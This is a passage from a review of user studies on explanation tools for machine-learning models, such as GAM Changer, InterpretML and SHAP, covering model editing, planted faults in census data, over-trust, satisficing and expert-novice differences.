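| 86 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 19.8% | 24.0% |
| 87 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 25.0% | 25.0% |

If the hospital admits everyone with a risk above 22%, the edit gets the patients aged 84 and 86 admitted. But the model's accuracy at the usual cut-off of 50% stays the same, because none of these patients has a risk near 50%.

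GAM Changer lets users measure an edit's effect on the affected patients alone. The pneumonia model's predicted risk dropped sharply after the age of 100, to about that of someone thirty years younger, and the team raised it to the level of slightly younger patients. Accuracy across the 5,000 patients they had loaded fell by only 0.0004, or two people, but those two were 7% of the 28 patients in the edited range. Both had survived, and the edited model predicted that they would die. Another panel showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women.

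Users can undo any edit, and the tool stores each one with the time and a note of the reasons. Users must review and confirm all their edits before saving the model.

### Whose belief goes into the model

Wang and colleagues also gave the tool to seven data scientists who used GAMs at work, four of them in finance. Participants had a list of suggested edits and explored a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan. All seven had seen nonsensical curves in their own models, and most already corrected them in other ways, such as dropping a feature or trying different training settings until the trends looked right. Two had to correct them because lenders must explain their decisions to applicants. All seven gave the tool the highest rating for enjoyment.

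The participants disagreed about what to correct. The model rated applicants with almost no debt as less likely to repay than those with a little more, and one suggested task was to raise the lower score. Five participants thought the original pattern made sense, because people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of them raised the score anyway. One argued that other features would capture inexperience, and the other did not want a model to penalise people for having no debt, which is a judgement about fairness rather than about who repays. Another participant kept the pattern, and another would have asked finance experts first.

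One participant objected that anyone in charge of a model could now write in whatever relationship they wanted, instead of letting the model learn it from data. Another thought it more "objective" to retrain the model until it learned the expected pattern. But retraining this way also puts a person's belief into the model, and it leaves less of a record.

A more open way to do this is to state the expectation before training. In *ParamBoost*, Salvadé and Hillel (2026) present a GAM whose builder can require a curve to be smooth or to rise throughout. They report that applying such constraints selectively reduces accuracy only modestly. Constraining a curve before training also lets the other curves adapt during training, which they can't do after a manual edit.

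Wang and colleagues reply that the tool gives feedback throughout editing and that edits are documented and reversible. They concede that users could still overfit the model, introduce a harmful bias or deliberately manipulate predictions, and they call for guidelines and for research on auditing edits. This is a serious gap, because users can't tell a good edit from a bad one by checking accuracy on existing data. Accuracy on the hospital's records may fall when someone removes the asthma effect, but it may also fall when someone adds an effect based on superstition. Wang and colleagues accept that the real test is how an edited model performs in its intended use, and they planned to follow the edited sepsis model in a large hospital.

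Their study also didn't measure whether editing improved anyone's understanding of a model. *Editable XAI* (2026) tried to estimate this for rules instead of curves. It had 14 people from a university edit a rule, then tested how well they could predict the behaviour of a model trained with it.

More recent work with editable GAMs shows that experts can misjudge a curve. In *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find overshooting tops, the domes of cloud that rise above severe thunderstorms, in satellite images. One curve had a spike at low brightness, and the researchers first assumed that the model was using shadows. When they looked up the pixels behind the spike, they found small, low clouds and darker regions instead. They flattened the spike only after they had searched the training images extensively and found that such brightness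 values never occurred in the anvil clouds of storms.

Mitchell and colleagues also found that editing in too much detail made the model perform worse. They recommend making the first round of edits on the training data, checking the result on held-out data, and avoiding major changes based on a single example.

Even a scientifically sound edit can make predictions worse. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes a GAM, with added terms for pairs of features, that predicts where the ground will slide sideways during an earthquake. The researchers trained the model on sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. It predicted less risk where groundwater was very shallow, although wet soil is more likely to slide. Only 21 training sites had such shallow groundwater, and only two of them slid. The researchers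 replaced the curves for groundwater, shaking and distance to a river with ones that fit the physics, and corrected parts of the related pair terms.

Accuracy on the test sites fell from 0.80 to 0.75. The edits corrected 56 predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong, 78 of them false alarms. A physician might accept extra false alarms to be cautious, but the edited model was also worse at ranking sites by risk, with AUC falling from 0.88 to 0.80.

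At one site 90 metres from a river, the shaking was strong but the ground did not slide. The original model predicted this correctly, largely because it gave the combination of river distance and shaking a score of −3.7. The edit changed that score to +3.2 and made the prediction wrong. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the original model was right for the wrong reason, because it used the available features as a proxy for something missing from the data, such as soil type. They may be correct, but the edited model has no information about soil either, and it has lost the proxy. They tested both models only on sites from Christchurch, where the proxy still works. Data from another earthquake would show whether the edited curves predict better elsewhere.

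## Six data problems hidden in a census dataset: what data scientists found and missed

In a study published in 2020, Kaur and colleagues hid data problems in a well-known dataset, gave eleven data scientists an explanation tool, and recorded which problems they noticed. Because the problems were planted, the study could also show what the data scientists missed, which the Gamut study, with no planted faults, could not. Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 more people to learn what data scientists think the tools' charts mean.

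To choose realistic problems, Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company for about 40 minutes each. Six difficulties recurred, and five concerned the data: missing values filled in badly, changes over time, duplicate categories, redundant features and arbitrary groupings. The sixth was improving a model after looking at only a few cases. They don't claim the list is complete, but its emphasis on data matches what practitioners asked for in the company interviews.

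The contextual inquiry that followed used the Adult Income dataset, from the 1994 US census. Each record describes a person by details such as age, education, marital status and occupation, and a model predicts whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants received a GAM built with InterpretML, a free software package. The other five received the SHAP package, applied to a model made of many decision trees. Both packages draw a global chart that ranks the features, a chart for each feature, and a local chart for a single prediction.

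Participants read a printed tutorial, explored the data and charts in a notebook, and answered ten questions, six of which targeted the problems.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Sign in the charts | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Set age to 38, the average, for 10% of people earning over $50,000 | A spike at 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Changes in data | Asked whether the 1994 model would work on current data, after adjusting for inflation | None | 10 of 11 |
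| Duplicate categories | Listed federal employment under three names | Three entries for one kind of employer | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice | Two moderate bars instead of a long one | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary groups | Sorted weekly hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | A few wide steps | 3 of 11 |
| Debugging from few cases | Asked for improvements based on local charts of 20 wrong predictions | Too few cases to show a reliable pattern | 8 of 11 |

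### How the problems show, or fail to show

The spike at 38 appears because the false ages all belong to high earners. Suppose 200 people in the data really are 38 and 50 of them, or 25%, earn over $50,000. If the researchers change the age of another 300 high earners to 38, the share of high earners at that age becomes 350 out of 500, or 70%. The log-odds at 38 rise from −1.10 to 0.85, while those at 37 and 39 stay roughly the same. A GAM's age curve shows this as a narrow peak. The SHAP package draws one dot per person, so the dots at 38 sit higher than those at nearby ages.

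Filling gaps with the average is common. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (2024) reports that this tends to distort feature importance, especially when many values are missing. Real cases may be harder to spot than this one. If ages were missing equally often among high and low earners, the filled-in group would have an ordinary mix of incomes, and the curve at 38 would only move towards the average.

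To notice the duplicate categories, participants had to read the labels on the employment chart, where "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were separate entries, because the heights of the bars might not look odd. The chart for working hours also looks tidy, even though it gives someone who works 31 hours the same score as someone who works 59 and doesn't show the ordinary 40-hour week separately.

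Redundant features are deceptive because each copy looks less important than the information it carries. Suppose that a model predicts 0.30 without knowing a person's education and 0.50 once it knows it, so education has a SHAP value of 0.20. If the data contain two copies, A and B, and either one is enough to reach 0.50, whichever joins second adds nothing:

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
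|---|---|---|
| A joins first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 |
| B joins first | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If education's importance of 0.20 is split evenly among k copies of the feature, each copy gets 0.20/k. With two copies, each gets 0.10, so another feature with an importance of 0.15 ranks above both, although education as a whole contributes more. The split can also be uneven, because a model that uses only copy A can leave B with no importance. In a GAM, only the sum of the two education curves affects the prediction, so training can divide the effect between them in many ways. To see the problem, a reader has to recognise that the two names mean the same thing and consider their bars together.

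Participants hardly needed a chart to answer the question about changes in data. They were told that the data came from 1994 and asked whether the model would work today, which nearly names the problem. This may explain why ten of the eleven identified it. On the question about 20 wrong predictions, participants got credit for recognising that 20 cases were too few, which they could also do from general experience.

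That leaves four problems that participants had to spot in the charts. The 11 participants made 11 of the 44 possible discoveries, even though the scoring was generous and counted any expression of confusion, suspicion or a wish for more tests. Yet on a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 on average, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

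Baghele (2021), in *Understanding Data Scientists’ use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, repeated the test with ten data scientists at ING, a Dutch bank, using credit records instead of the census. Nine noticed the spike caused by replacing missing values with the average. Only one noticed the duplicate categories, two the redundant features and one the arbitrary groups. Excluding the spike, they made 4 of 30 possible discoveries, compared with 7 of 33 in the census study. A visible spike may therefore be fairly easy for some practitioners to notice, while problems that depend on the meaning of labels go unnoticed in both settings.

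But noticing a spike did not always lead to doubt. One ING participant wondered aloud why the curve jumped there, then gave the highest rating for both how well they understood the explanation and how reasonable they found it.

### What participants thought the tool was telling them

One participant saw on the age chart that age 38 had the strongest positive influence. The participant admitted not knowing why, but decided that it made sense because the explanation clearly showed it. The chart described the model accurately, but the model had learned from false ages. The participant wrongly treated an accurate description of the model as evidence that the model was sound.

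Another participant checked the age effect against averages in the dataset, found that they agreed with SHAP, and concluded that nothing was wrong. This was more careful, but the averages were based on the same corrupted ages, so the check could not have revealed the error. An independent check would have needed the original census records, or at least a count of how many people of each age the dataset contained.

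Some participants took a tool's popularity as a sign of quality. One who did not fully understand SHAP values assumed a popular tool must show them for a reason. Another thought a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". The participant who had accepted the spike at 38 was influenced by the tool's novelty. This person had never worked with anything that displayed a model in charts, and trusted the tool more because it seemed transparent.

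Kaur and colleagues describe two participants' behaviour as disuse, meaning that they relied on a tool too little, whereas misuse means relying on it too much. One complained that the GAM software offered a visualisation but no interpretation. The other realised that SHAP's charts were easy to misread, wanted to go back over every answer, and began to doubt that the tool added anything. The label seems harsh for the second participant, who had also noticed that the charts used incompatible scales and asked how anyone could judge a feature's weight without calipers. Many others overlooked the scales and misjudged how much each feature contributed.

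### A survey with scrambled explanations

To test these impressions on more people, Kaur and colleagues recruited data scientists through company mailing lists and social media. They kept 197 of 253 responses after removing gibberish and repeated text. Participants saw the same data and models as before, but instead of exploring them freely, they looked at prepared charts and the results of common commands. This took about 44 minutes.

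The researchers randomly assigned each person to the GAM or to SHAP, and to genuine or manipulated explanations. In the manipulated version, they rearranged the feature names on the global and local charts so that the features with the smallest contributions appeared most important, and vice versa. Someone who checked the explanations against common sense should have found these charts suspicious.

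Participants were less confident that the underlying model was reasonable when they saw the manipulated charts. But the manipulation did not significantly change how reasonable they found the explanations, how ready they thought the model was for use, or how many voiced suspicions. Few voiced suspicions in either version. Across all conditions, 18.3% rated the model's readiness low and 14.2% were neutral, so about two thirds leaned towards deploying it.

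Participants explained in their written answers how they reached this conclusion. One who saw manipulated charts wrote that it made sense for higher education, full-time private employment, a civilian spouse and white race to indicate a high income. Another, who saw genuine charts, thought the model was right to favour widowed people because they were more likely to inherit. Both explanations were plausible, but neither was evidence that the model worked. Others relied on the performance figures and their experience with such figures. Among those who resisted this conclusion, one asked whether a lender should approve loans based on marital status, and another wanted confidence intervals and an overall test score first.

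Participants who used the GAM read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, were more confident that they understood them, and found the task less mentally demanding. When the charts were manipulated, they also had less confidence in the model than SHAP users did. These results favour InterpretML over the SHAP package, but they don't show that additive models are easier to understand than Shapley values, because the two packages draw different charts and explained different models. Computing SHAP values for the GAM would have taken too long. The models' accuracy is unlikely to explain the results, since the two models scored 0.907 and 0.904 on test data.

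Microsoft Research's page on the study lists InterpretML, one of its own tools, as related, and three of InterpretML's creators were on the research team. The team also thanked Scott Lundberg, who co-invented SHAP, for his comments. It registered its planned comparisons before the analysis, which limits its freedom to pick favourable ones. But it made five comparisons for each of eight outcomes without correcting for their number, so about two of the forty would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if there were no real differences.

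### What the scores on the axes mean

The survey also asked participants to describe the axes in their own words. In every type of chart, one axis showed a score, labelled "Score" in the GAM software and "Shap value" in the SHAP package.

| Description of the score axis | Local chart | Chart for one feature | Global chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
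| Repeated the label | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

Each score on a local chart is one feature's contribution to the prediction, but many participants mistook it for the prediction itself or for the person's actual income group. Someone who makes this mistake might read a score of 0.3 for age as a 30% chance of earning over $50,000. If the score is in log-odds, it would raise a 20% chance to about 25%.

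The global chart is harder still, because its scores are averages. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) describes how both packages compute them and calls the result "makeshift". For N records, with φᵢⱼ as the contribution of feature j to prediction i, the score is

importanceⱼ = (1/N) × Σ |φᵢⱼ|

The vertical bars denote absolute value, so a feature that adds 0.4 for half the people and subtracts 0.4 for the other half scores 0.4, even though its contributions average to zero. The chart shows how strongly a feature moves predictions, but not in which direction. One of Baghele's participants misread the chart's bars as showing only positive effects and then struggled to decide whether the ranking was correct.

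These percentages may slightly overstate how little participants understood, since some who answered "score" may have known more than they wrote near the end of a long survey. But about half the descriptions showed no understanding, and participants also expected the charts to do things the tools couldn't, such as automatically check for social bias or unfair outcomes.

More experienced participants read the charts better, but had less confidence in the explanations and the model, and were less willing to deploy it. The correlations between experience and confidence are only −0.17 for the explanations and −0.27 for the model, though Kaur and colleagues call these links strong. Experience thus accounts for about 3% of the variation in confidence in the explanations and 7% for the model. The team had not preregistered these analyses.

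Individual answers show that experience was only loosely linked to noticing problems. A participant with two months' experience worried that the model credited people aged 35 to 39 with a boom that would not follow them as they grew older. Another with four years' experience looked at manipulated charts and saw no red flags. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) also found that experts were driven more by efficiency and caution, and novices by curiosity.

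### Does this amount to over-trust?

Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists over-trust and misuse explanation tools. The contextual inquiry alone is weak support for this because every participant had a tool. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the charts made people less critical or helped them find problems they would otherwise have missed. Participants' ratings of trust in the tool rose only from 3.70 to 3.90 after they used it, and eleven people are too few to draw conclusions from that change.

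Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) supplied part of the missing comparison in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They recreated the fault at age 38 and trained a program to detect it from the same kind of information a person would see. The program was right 63.2% of the time with SHAP values for one record, 84% with ten records and 99.8% with a hundred. The figures for the GAM were similar. The explanations therefore contain evidence of the fault, but someone who looks only at individual predictions will probably miss it.

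The researchers then tested 80 online workers, 20 for each type of display, with charts that combined 1,000 records. The workers practised on 15 examples with feedback before judging 15 new ones. Those with SHAP charts were right 67.4% of the time and those with GAM charts 64.4%, compared with 40.7% for those who saw only the model's predictions. These workers were not data scientists, and they knew they had to decide whether a fault was present, so their scores can't be compared directly with the four out of eleven. But the explanations clearly helped them, so the charts alone are unlikely to explain what the data scientists missed.

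The wording of the questions may have mattered more. Kaur and colleagues asked about the relationship between age and income, so participants could answer by describing the curve. Most participants were also unfamiliar with the data, and the tutorial was short. The researchers had prepared the dataset, the model and the tool, so participants could reasonably have assumed that the data had already been cleaned. If they did, they were trusting the researchers, and the study can't distinguish that from trust in the tool. A data scientist at work may make the same assumption about a colleague's dataset, but usually has more time to check.

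The ING results also suggest that over-trust depends on the setting. Baghele found little misuse of the tool and nobody who relied on its popularity. Several participants wanted to ask business colleagues whether an explanation made sense. Participants' average willingness to deploy the model was 2.85 out of 7. The low score may not reflect caution about explanations, because some participants objected to the model's low accuracy, and Baghele alone interpreted the interviews.

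The survey provides better evidence because people with genuine and manipulated charts had the same unfamiliar data and the same kind of tutorial, so those conditions can't explain why the two groups rated the model about equally ready for use. The groups had only about 100 people each, so the survey may have missed a small difference, and participants faced no consequences for a wrong rating. Still, many participants seem to have sensed that something was wrong without letting it change their decision.

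The data scientists were not simply overconfident, either. In the survey, respondents who felt they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (correlation 0.49). But the reading questions asked only what the charts displayed, such as which feature ranked third, so a respondent could answer all of them correctly with manipulated charts without questioning whether the ranking was believable.

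### Advice to designers, and how far tools have followed it

Kaur and colleagues advise designers to let users question an explanation and get a response. One participant had found the charts hard to evaluate without a hypothesis and wanted the tool to follow up on what the user concluded. The researchers mention tools that let people explore an explanation in more depth or compare the results of several methods. They also want tools to encourage slow, deliberate reasoning, because a clean chart is easy to judge quickly even when its details need more thought. They recommend that specialists in machine learning and human-computer interaction work together from the start, with user studies at each stage.

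Tools have since become more interactive. Kaur (2024), who reused the census data in a later experiment, describes tools that let users explore data and models interactively, including by analysing "what if" questions. The original census study can't fully explain this shift, since Gamut already offered such questions in 2019. GAM Changer comes closer to the advice about deliberate reasoning by requiring users to review their edits, but this slows them down only when they change a curve, not when they read one.

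The axes show less sign of progress. In 2021, Baghele's participants still asked what a GAM score meant and whether the software had normalised it. One found that a chart's vertical axis marked only −2, 0 and 2. A label such as "change in log-odds of earning over $50,000" would at least make clear that the score is not a prediction, and it requires no new interactive features.

The study's lead author later doubted that better displays would be enough. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) argue that people tend to stop looking once they have a plausible explanation, even if a more accurate one is available. They suggest that a diagnostic system for hospitals should also show patients with similar symptoms but a different diagnosis, and should ask each member of the care team to judge the case alone before they discuss it. For the census model, this would mean showing high and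 low earners with nearly identical records, and having two data scientists write down their doubts separately. They base these proposals on research into how organisations avoid failures, so an experiment is still needed to show whether such steps would help anyone notice a false age of 38.

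## Practitioners with and without explanation tools, and experts compared with novices

The census study gave every participant an explanation tool, so it could not show how data scientists would have done without one. Its lead author, Kaur, later made that comparison with Conrad and other colleagues in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024). They asked 119 practitioners five questions about a model and its data, and those without a ready-made tool answered more of them correctly than those with one.

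The experiment reused the census records and two of the earlier faults. A tenth of high earners had a false age of 38, and education appeared twice. Participants worked in an online notebook that contained the data and a trained model, and answered the questions in a separate survey. The team registered its hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data.

The study had five groups. Two had static charts, one group's from a GAM and the other's from SHAP applied to a model made of many decision trees. Two had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard with the GAM and Google's What-If Tool with the tree model and SHAP. Both tools let users edit a person's details, compare cases and look for changes that would reverse a prediction. The control group had a similar tree model without ready-made explanations. Its members could write code to produce their own, and they received hints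 with code for ranking the features and a link to a package that explains single predictions.

### Settling for a good-enough answer

Kaur and colleagues expected people with static charts to settle on an answer too soon. They drew on bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people decide sensibly within limits of time, information and mental capacity. Because people can't weigh every option, they often satisfice, or choose an option that meets their own standard of good enough.

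Let u(a) be how good option a looks on inspection, and c the person's standard. Someone who maximises inspects all the options and takes the one with the highest u(a). Someone who satisfices goes through them in the order in which they come to attention, and stops at the first one for which

u(a) ≥ c

The outcome depends on the standard and the order, so a chart can change a person's answer just by making one option easier to notice, even if every number in it is right.

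A good-enough answer may well be correct. Kaur and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived, and the task is to find a change that would reverse the prediction. Cutting the fare from $52.55 to $10 seems sensible because cheap cabins were on the lower decks, and it does reverse the prediction. Raising the age to 70 seems just as sensible, but the prediction stays the same because the passenger is still in first class.

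For the census task, the team predicted that people with static charts would spend less time and effort, open fewer hints, and choose plausible answers over accurate ones. It hoped interactive tools would hold people's attention longer and lead to more accurate answers.

### One question and its five answers

One question showed a person's details and a chart of how much each feature contributed, with the model's prediction cropped out. Participants had to say what the model predicted and why. The five options appeared in random order, and each represented a different kind of reasoning.

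| Kind of answer | Predicted income | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Over $50,000 | The positive contributions outweigh the negative ones |
| Plausible and accurate | Over $50,000 | The person's values are ones that raise income in the charts for single features |
| Visually plausible but wrong | $50,000 or less | The intercept has a large negative influence |
| Heuristically plausible but wrong | $50,000 or less | The person has never married |
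| Inaccurate | $50,000 or less | The negative contributions outweigh the positive ones |

The intercept is the model's constant, β₀ in the formula for a GAM. Suppose that it is −1.2 on the log-odds scale, that education adds 0.9, working hours 0.8 and age 0.6, and that never having married subtracts 0.7. The sum is

−1.2 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.4

which means a 60% chance of a high income. But the constant has the longest bar on the chart, and it points towards a low income. Someone who stops there chooses the third answer. Psychologists call this anchoring, or deciding from the first piece of information one notices. Someone who recalls that married people tend to earn more may choose the fourth answer, which is an example of the availability heuristic, or relying on whatever comes to mind most easily.

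The other four questions were about which feature to remove, at which ages people were most likely to have a high income, why the model had misclassified someone, and which change would reverse a prediction.

In the worked question, control participants could see the same chart by opening a hint. They opened about three of the five hints on average, so many of them probably saw the chart. The experiment therefore compared people who received explanations without asking with people who had to request or produce them, not with people who had none.

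### Faster and less accurate

| Group | People | Minutes on the questions | Effort (1–7) | Hints opened (of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25 | 19.65 | 4.16 | 3.08 | 59.2% |
| GAM charts | 24 | 3.90 | 3.29 | 1.42 | 44.2% |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.63 | 3.49 | 1.48 | 42.4% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.25 | 4.47 | 3.18 | 40.9% |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.64 | 4.72 | 3.52 | 41.7% |

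Kaur and colleagues summarise the result as "17% less accurate", meaning 17 percentage points. The control group scored 59.2% and the four tool groups together scored 42.3%, a relative drop of 29%. On average, control participants got about three of the five questions right and tool users about two.

The times are harder to interpret. Control participants who wanted a chart had to find, write and debug code, so some of their extra minutes went into programming rather than thinking about the model. Their times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 17 minutes, so a few very slow people may have raised the average. The paper reports an F value (which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them) of 4.15 for time, but the printed means and standard deviations imply about 17. At least one of the printed figures therefore appears to be wrong, although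 the difference would be significant either way.

Participants were no more accurate with the interactive tools than with static charts. They spent no more time, but they opened more hints and found the tools more tiring. One What-If Tool user complained, "There are a ton of colors + words + toggles going on". Kaur and colleagues conclude that people took shortcuts to avoid the effort, a state they call "surviving".

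Users of the Explanation Dashboard spent an average of 39 seconds per question, including reading time. Few people could learn an unfamiliar dashboard that quickly. The recorded times may be too low, because the team had trouble measuring how long people explored the data before answering. If the times are roughly right, the result is little evidence of how much an interactive tool can help someone who has learned to use it.

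### Scores close to guessing

Two of the five options in each question counted as correct, so someone who picked at random would score 40% on average. Kaur and colleagues do not calculate this baseline. The tool groups gave 199 correct answers out of 470, and guessing would have produced about 188, give or take 11, so their overall score was close to chance.

The types of answer can be compared with guessing in the same way. The shares below follow from the paper's counts and accuracy scores.

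| Kind of answer | Expected from guessing | Control group | Tool groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20% | 55.2% | 25.3% |
| Plausible and accurate | 20% | 4.0% | 17.0% |
| Plausible but wrong (two options) | 40% | 35.2% | 42.6% |
| Inaccurate | 20% | 5.6% | 15.1% |

Kaur and colleagues take the many plausible answers as a sign of satisficing. But tool users chose plausible options 59.6% of the time, and guessing would give 60%, since three of the five options were plausible. When tool users were wrong, they chose a plausible option in 200 of 271 cases (74%), compared with 44 of 51 (86%) for control participants and 67% expected from guessing. If tools made plausible errors more tempting, the tool users' percentage should have been the higher of the two groups.

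Not everyone in the tool groups was guessing, however, since participants chose the accurate option somewhat more often than chance would predict and the inaccurate one less often. The team reports that most of the plausible errors were the visually obvious ones, whereas random picking would have produced roughly equal numbers of both kinds. Some participants described shortcuts in their written comments. One GAM user guessed which features mattered from experience with similar datasets, and a What-If Tool user thought common sense was enough to answer without looking at feature importance.

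The tool groups therefore probably included some people who looked quickly and accepted what they saw, and others who clicked through the survey for the $25 gift card. The team removed only seven responses for spam-like text. Toolmakers might be able to help the first kind of participant with a better display, but not the second.

### What random assignment would rule out

If participants were assigned to groups at random, each group would have had about the same share of careless people. Those in the control group could also have guessed, since nobody forced them to write code. Prior carelessness could then not explain the gap. The tools themselves would have to make people less careful, which is close to what Kaur and colleagues claim. They call their study a controlled experiment and report the size of each group, but never state that assignment was random. It probably was, since survey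 software makes this easy.

Random assignment doesn't prevent bias from people dropping out afterwards. The team intended the control condition to be the hardest of the five and added hints so that fewer people would give up, but it does not report how many left each group. If the least motivated people left the control group, those who remained would look slower and more accurate even if the tools had no effect. The group sizes offer some reassurance, because heavy losses should have left the control group smaller than the others, and with 25 people it was as large as any. However, the team does not report whether it kept recruiting until every group was full, and if it did, the group sizes offer no reassurance.

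Control participants had no charts in front of them at first, but they also wrote more code and read more documentation, so even a perfectly randomised comparison could not show which of these differences helped. A sixth group that received charts and also had to write code would help to separate their effects. The experiment suggests that practitioners may use an explanation better when they have to obtain it themselves. It does not show that explanations harm understanding in general. Chen and colleagues' online workers, who had practised on that one fault, detected the false age much better with charts than without them.

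Satisficing implies that people stop too early, so more time or a reward for correct answers should reduce errors. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) describe another possible cause, which is that people don't realise what an explanation leaves out. They interviewed nine lay people about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants generally understood what an explanation showed. When they wanted to know something it didn't show, they often made up an assumption about how it worked and answered from that. Some judged a feature's importance from the shape of its curve.

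Access to more explanations, through a dashboard or an ordinary chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells users when the current explanation can't answer their question and offers one that can. In an online study with 316 people, this chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

The census experiment can't distinguish these two accounts. A participant who blamed the intercept may have stopped at the longest bar, or may have studied the chart carefully without knowing that the bars have to be added up. If practitioners make the second mistake, slowing them down will not help much unless the tool also includes instructions for reading the chart. Giving some participants more time and others a lesson in reading the chart would show which account fits better.

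A more realistic test would measure the models people build. *No, this is not how it's supposed to be* is the registered plan for such an experiment. Professional software developers are to build a model that estimates property prices, some with ready-made explanation tools and some without, and the outcomes include how well their models predict. A practitioner could do badly on questions about charts and still build a better model with a tool's help, or answer the questions well without building a better model.

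### Doubt, ease of use and experience

Kaur and colleagues also found that more accurate participants were less confident in their answers (correlation −0.25), more inclined to believe that the data contained errors (0.30), and less willing to see the data and model used in practice (−0.28). The researchers suggest that designers might use features normally considered faults, such as lower usability.

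The correlations do not support that advice well, because they combine all five groups. The control group was more accurate and more cautious than the others, which alone could produce such correlations even if confidence and accuracy were unrelated within each group. Kaur and colleagues present these analyses only as a source of hypotheses.

More surprisingly, they found that neither experience with machine learning nor with explanation tools predicted whether a person satisficed. People who had spent more hours using such tools were somewhat less likely to choose the visually obvious wrong answer, but experience explained only about 9% of the variation in that choice. In the census survey, more experienced people had read the charts better and trusted them less. So experience may help people avoid a misleading bar without making them examine the rest of the chart.

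### Two ways of working with SHAP

Naqvi and colleagues studied how experience affects people's work by watching 12 experts and 11 novices explore a model that predicts survival on the Titanic. Participants read a SHAP tutorial and thought aloud while working in a notebook, where they could write their own code. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions and took part in an interview. Sessions lasted 68 minutes on average.

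The experts began by asking what the data was for and what the study was meant to achieve. They criticised how the researchers had prepared the data and formed hypotheses to check. One wondered whether a passenger's cabin was related to travel class and could be a useful feature. The experts usually examined one SHAP plot of each type closely and skimmed the rest. They used SHAP to check ideas they already had, and often ignored it in favour of their own code.

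The novices followed the notebook from top to bottom and moved quickly to the model's predictions and the SHAP plots. They read each plot closely, asked what the colours and axes meant, and went back to the plots before answering questions. They preferred simple bar charts, while the experts preferred denser displays, such as a table comparing similar passengers with different predictions. Hohman and colleagues saw a similar pattern among Gamut's users.

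Novices tended to treat SHAP as the truth about the data. One saw that predicted survival fell with age and supposed that older people had not made it onto the lifeboats. Another wrongly recalled from an earlier SHAP plot that men were more likely to survive, and decided that the plot for one passenger fitted this pattern. A different novice correctly read from the plots that women were more likely to survive. Comparing SHAP plots with each other could not expose the mistake, but counting survivors by sex would have.

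Experts were more sceptical, but their scepticism was sometimes misplaced. One could not tell whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope (the change in the output per unit of a feature). It is a feature's contribution to a single prediction. Several experts noticed signs that the model had overfitted to unusual passengers, and blamed SHAP for them. Only two recognised that the fault lay in the data and the model, and that SHAP had helped to reveal it.

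The experts took a faulty model as proof that the description of it was wrong. A participant in the census study made the opposite mistake, taking an accurate description of a model as proof that the model was sound. People who make the experts' mistake may abandon a tool just when it has revealed a fault.

Many experts also satisficed, in that they felt they understood enough after a first round of exploration, stopped consulting the plots and relied on their early impressions. Naqvi and colleagues see this as a downside of efficiency, because established routines save time but make people less open to surprises. Novices had fewer routines and noticed unusual cases that experts overlooked.

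On the ten questions, novices scored 80.9% and experts 74.2%, a difference of less than one question. With standard deviations of 16.4 and 17.3 points, the standard error of the difference is

√(16.4²/11 + 17.3²/12) ≈ 7.0 points

The observed gap of 6.7 points is smaller than this, so it is not good evidence that either group was better. Some questions also tested whether people could distinguish types of SHAP plot or interpret their colours, which would favour anyone who had studied the tutorial. Novices spent 12.1% of their session on the tutorial and experts 8.7%. The experts did not seem to notice any disadvantage, as they rated their confidence at 6.1 out of 7, compared with 5.95 for the novices.

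Naqvi and colleagues suggest that tools should give experts shortcuts and details of how SHAP computes its values, and prompt novices to compare explanations with the raw data. They also propose that experts and novices working together write down their interpretations separately before discussing them, so that experts don't silence novices too soon by voicing doubts. Every participant in their study worked alone, so testing this proposal would require a trial with mixed pairs.

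### Harsher ratings from experts

In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) compared ten novices and ten experts who used DashAI, an open-source program for building models without writing code. Participants used SHAP and two global methods, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, to explain a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Permutation importance measures how much worse the model performs when the values of one feature are shuffled, and a partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature changes.

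Experts were more critical of the explanations, especially of whether they were complete and detailed enough. Novices rated them higher overall, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). Novices also tended to trust the system more readily, but the trust questionnaire was not very consistent, and Abarca and colleagues advise caution in interpreting it.

At least 80% of participants completed each explanation task. To pass an interpretation task, a participant had to display the explanation and interpret it aloud, but the listed criteria do not require the interpretation to be correct. The success rates therefore show that participants could operate the software, not that they understood the explanations.

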